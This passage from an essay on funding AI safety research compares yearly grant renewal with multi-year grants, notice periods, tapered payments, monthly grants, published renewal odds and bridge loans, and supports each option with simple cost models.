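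### Does rapid AI progress favour short grants?

A research plan can go out of date within a year when AI is advancing quickly, as ARIA's plan for machine learning did in 2025. A funder that makes short grants can drop such a plan at the next renewal. Aaron Scher added in Carey's thread that longer grants may discourage people from changing direction. Someone with two years left on a grant has more reason to carry on than someone who has to apply every year and can propose new work as easily as old. Scher had noticed that having any grant made him less likely to switch.

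Yearly grants can also tie a group to an old plan. If a group has to apply six months before its money runs out, it describes in month 6 the work it will do from month 13 to month 24, so by the end of the second grant its plan is 18 months old. Three years of money restricted to one project would be even worse, but three years of general support would avoid the problem. Scher suggested much the same solution, with three-year grants that people may openly use for something better if they find it.

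Fast AI progress also gives a funder less time to use what it learns. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two. If the funder in the example cares only about the next two years, it gains 0.2 units from yearly renewal instead of 0.4, and a loss of just under 8 percent of output cancels the gain. Over five years the gain would be 0.8 units, and a loss of about 13 percent would cancel it. A funder that expects very powerful AI soon therefore has less reason to keep its options open, while yearly renewal makes the group's staff feel insecure from the first day.

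Coefficient Giving's recent grants are consistent with this reasoning. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in late summer 2026 that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that groups need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient has also made faster decisions, approving $10 million for a new mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

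Coefficient knows Redwood and Epoch well, so it had little to learn from another one-year trial. Fast approval also makes short grants less harmful, because a group that can get an answer in two weeks doesn't have to apply half a year ahead. But a small group can't assume it will be treated like a famous mathematician, and Muehlhauser's account of groups waiting for renewals dates from only a few months earlier.

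A serious argument for flexibility is that AI systems may soon be able to do the work much more cheaply, in which case a funder that had committed all its money to salaries would miss the best opportunity. Scher thought in 2023 that there was more than a 20 percent chance that funders should be saving a significant amount to buy computing power for automated alignment researchers. If other uses of the money became worth 1.5 units a year from the second year, yearly renewal would be worth 5.0 units, against 4.2 for the commitment. Insecurity would have to reduce the group's output by 21 percent to cancel the difference.

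Scher also gave reasons why this might not happen. Computing power could become very expensive, a government or company could restrict who used the best models, or the work could still depend on a few human researchers. In that last case, funders would need experienced alignment groups to direct the automated work, and could not create them at short notice. Coefficient expects to fund larger computing budgets for its grantees, which suggests a compromise in which funders commit to salaries for several years and decide on computing separately each year.

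Funders also disagree about how soon to expect powerful AI when they plan. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, people who want to make it safe will have more time to build up resources and improve their strategy. This is a reason for funders to keep some money back rather than automatically spend everything as though AI will arrive very soon, but they can do that while still making long grants to the groups they support. For those groups, fast progress seems to strengthen the case for general support more than the case for short grants.

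### Between one year and three

Funders can get some of the benefits of both approaches. Montgomery suggested long grants that either side could end by giving notice, as in many jobs. In the example, suppose the funder agrees to a three-year grant but can give six months' notice after the first year. It then pays a weak group for half a year longer than under yearly renewal:

0.4 × 0.5 years × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 units

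The arrangement is worth 4.5, so the funder keeps three quarters of the gain from being able to stop funding. If notice removes the staff's insecurity, the arrangement is better than yearly renewal whenever that insecurity would have reduced the group's output by more than about 2.6 percent. Six months is also roughly the time a group needs to win another large grant, much longer than the six weeks' notice in the British government's model agreement.

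*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* recommends a similar design, with at least two years of funding. Reviews after six and 12 months would catch projects that have gone badly wrong. The paper cites focused research organisations, which are temporary institutes that each work on one technical problem with up to five years of funding. Austin looked at this model in 2023 but counted only about three such organisations and thought it was too early to judge them. A six-month review should look for serious management failures, because few research ideas will have produced much evidence by then.

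Another commenter in Carey's thread proposed tapering payments. A funder that gives $1 million for next year would automatically add $200,000 for the year after, so the group would always have money to slow down. This works like a small exit grant, except that the group knows about it from the start and can count it as committed income. For a group that spends $1 million a year, the $200,000 would cover about ten weeks, which is long enough to give staff proper notice but too short to find another large funder. A taper of $500,000 would allow time for both, at about the same cost to the funder as six months' notice.

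Austin proposed a monthly grant that continues by default, with regular updates from the grantee. This removes the yearly application and lets problems come up early. A commenter named Elizabeth could imagine being very happy with it, but only with a good grantmaker, and good grantmakers were already scarce. Habryka estimated in Linch and colleagues that LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. A half-hour conversation each month with each of 250 grantees would take 1,500 hours a year, most of one person's working time. Monthly grants also give a group only one month of committed income, so it could not responsibly offer anyone a two-year job. They suit a single researcher with savings better than a group with employees, unless the funder also promises several months' notice.

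Funders could instead tell grantees how likely they are to get more money. The researcher porby misunderstood the funding situation, applied late, was turned down and had to stop safety research for a while. Porby could cope with losing a grant with six months' warning. Habryka, then running the Lightspeed Grants funding round, offered to tell applicants his estimate of their chances, which was over 95 percent for some. An Open Philanthropy grantee in the thread complained of not knowing what would lead to more funding or when to expect an answer, and had heard the same from others.

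A funder can easily state the odds of renewal, but a director needs to know how accurate they are. The funder could publish its record each year, including, for example, how many of the groups it gave an 80 percent chance were renewed. Even accurate odds can mislead if one event could affect every grantee. If a funder gives 20 groups a 95 percent chance of renewal each, a director might expect one of them to lose its grant. But if the 5 percent is mostly the risk that the funder runs short of money, usually none will lose their grants and occasionally all 20 will, just when other funders are receiving the most applications. The funder should therefore say how much of the risk comes from its own finances.

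Bridge loans cover the wait between a grant decision and the payment. Elizabeth received a decision from Lightspeed within a week but was still waiting for the cheque two months later. She suggested a formal system of advances, run either as a charity or for a fee paid by the grantmakers. Habryka liked the idea and hoped to send money within a day or two once the legal arrangements were ready.

The cost of such a loan depends on whether the funder has already decided. A group that spends $1 million a year needs $250,000 to cover three months, and the interest at 10 percent a year is $6,250. If Coefficient has conditionally approved the grant, the chance that it falls through is under 0.5 percent, so the lender's expected loss is less than $1,250, even if it would recover nothing. If the group is still waiting for a decision and has a 90 percent chance of success, the expected loss is $25,000,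 four times the interest. A commercial lender would probably refuse, and a charity that made many of these loans would lose a tenth of the money it lent. The funder could instead make the loan itself, then count it toward the grant if it approves the application, or let the group keep it as notice pay if it doesn't.
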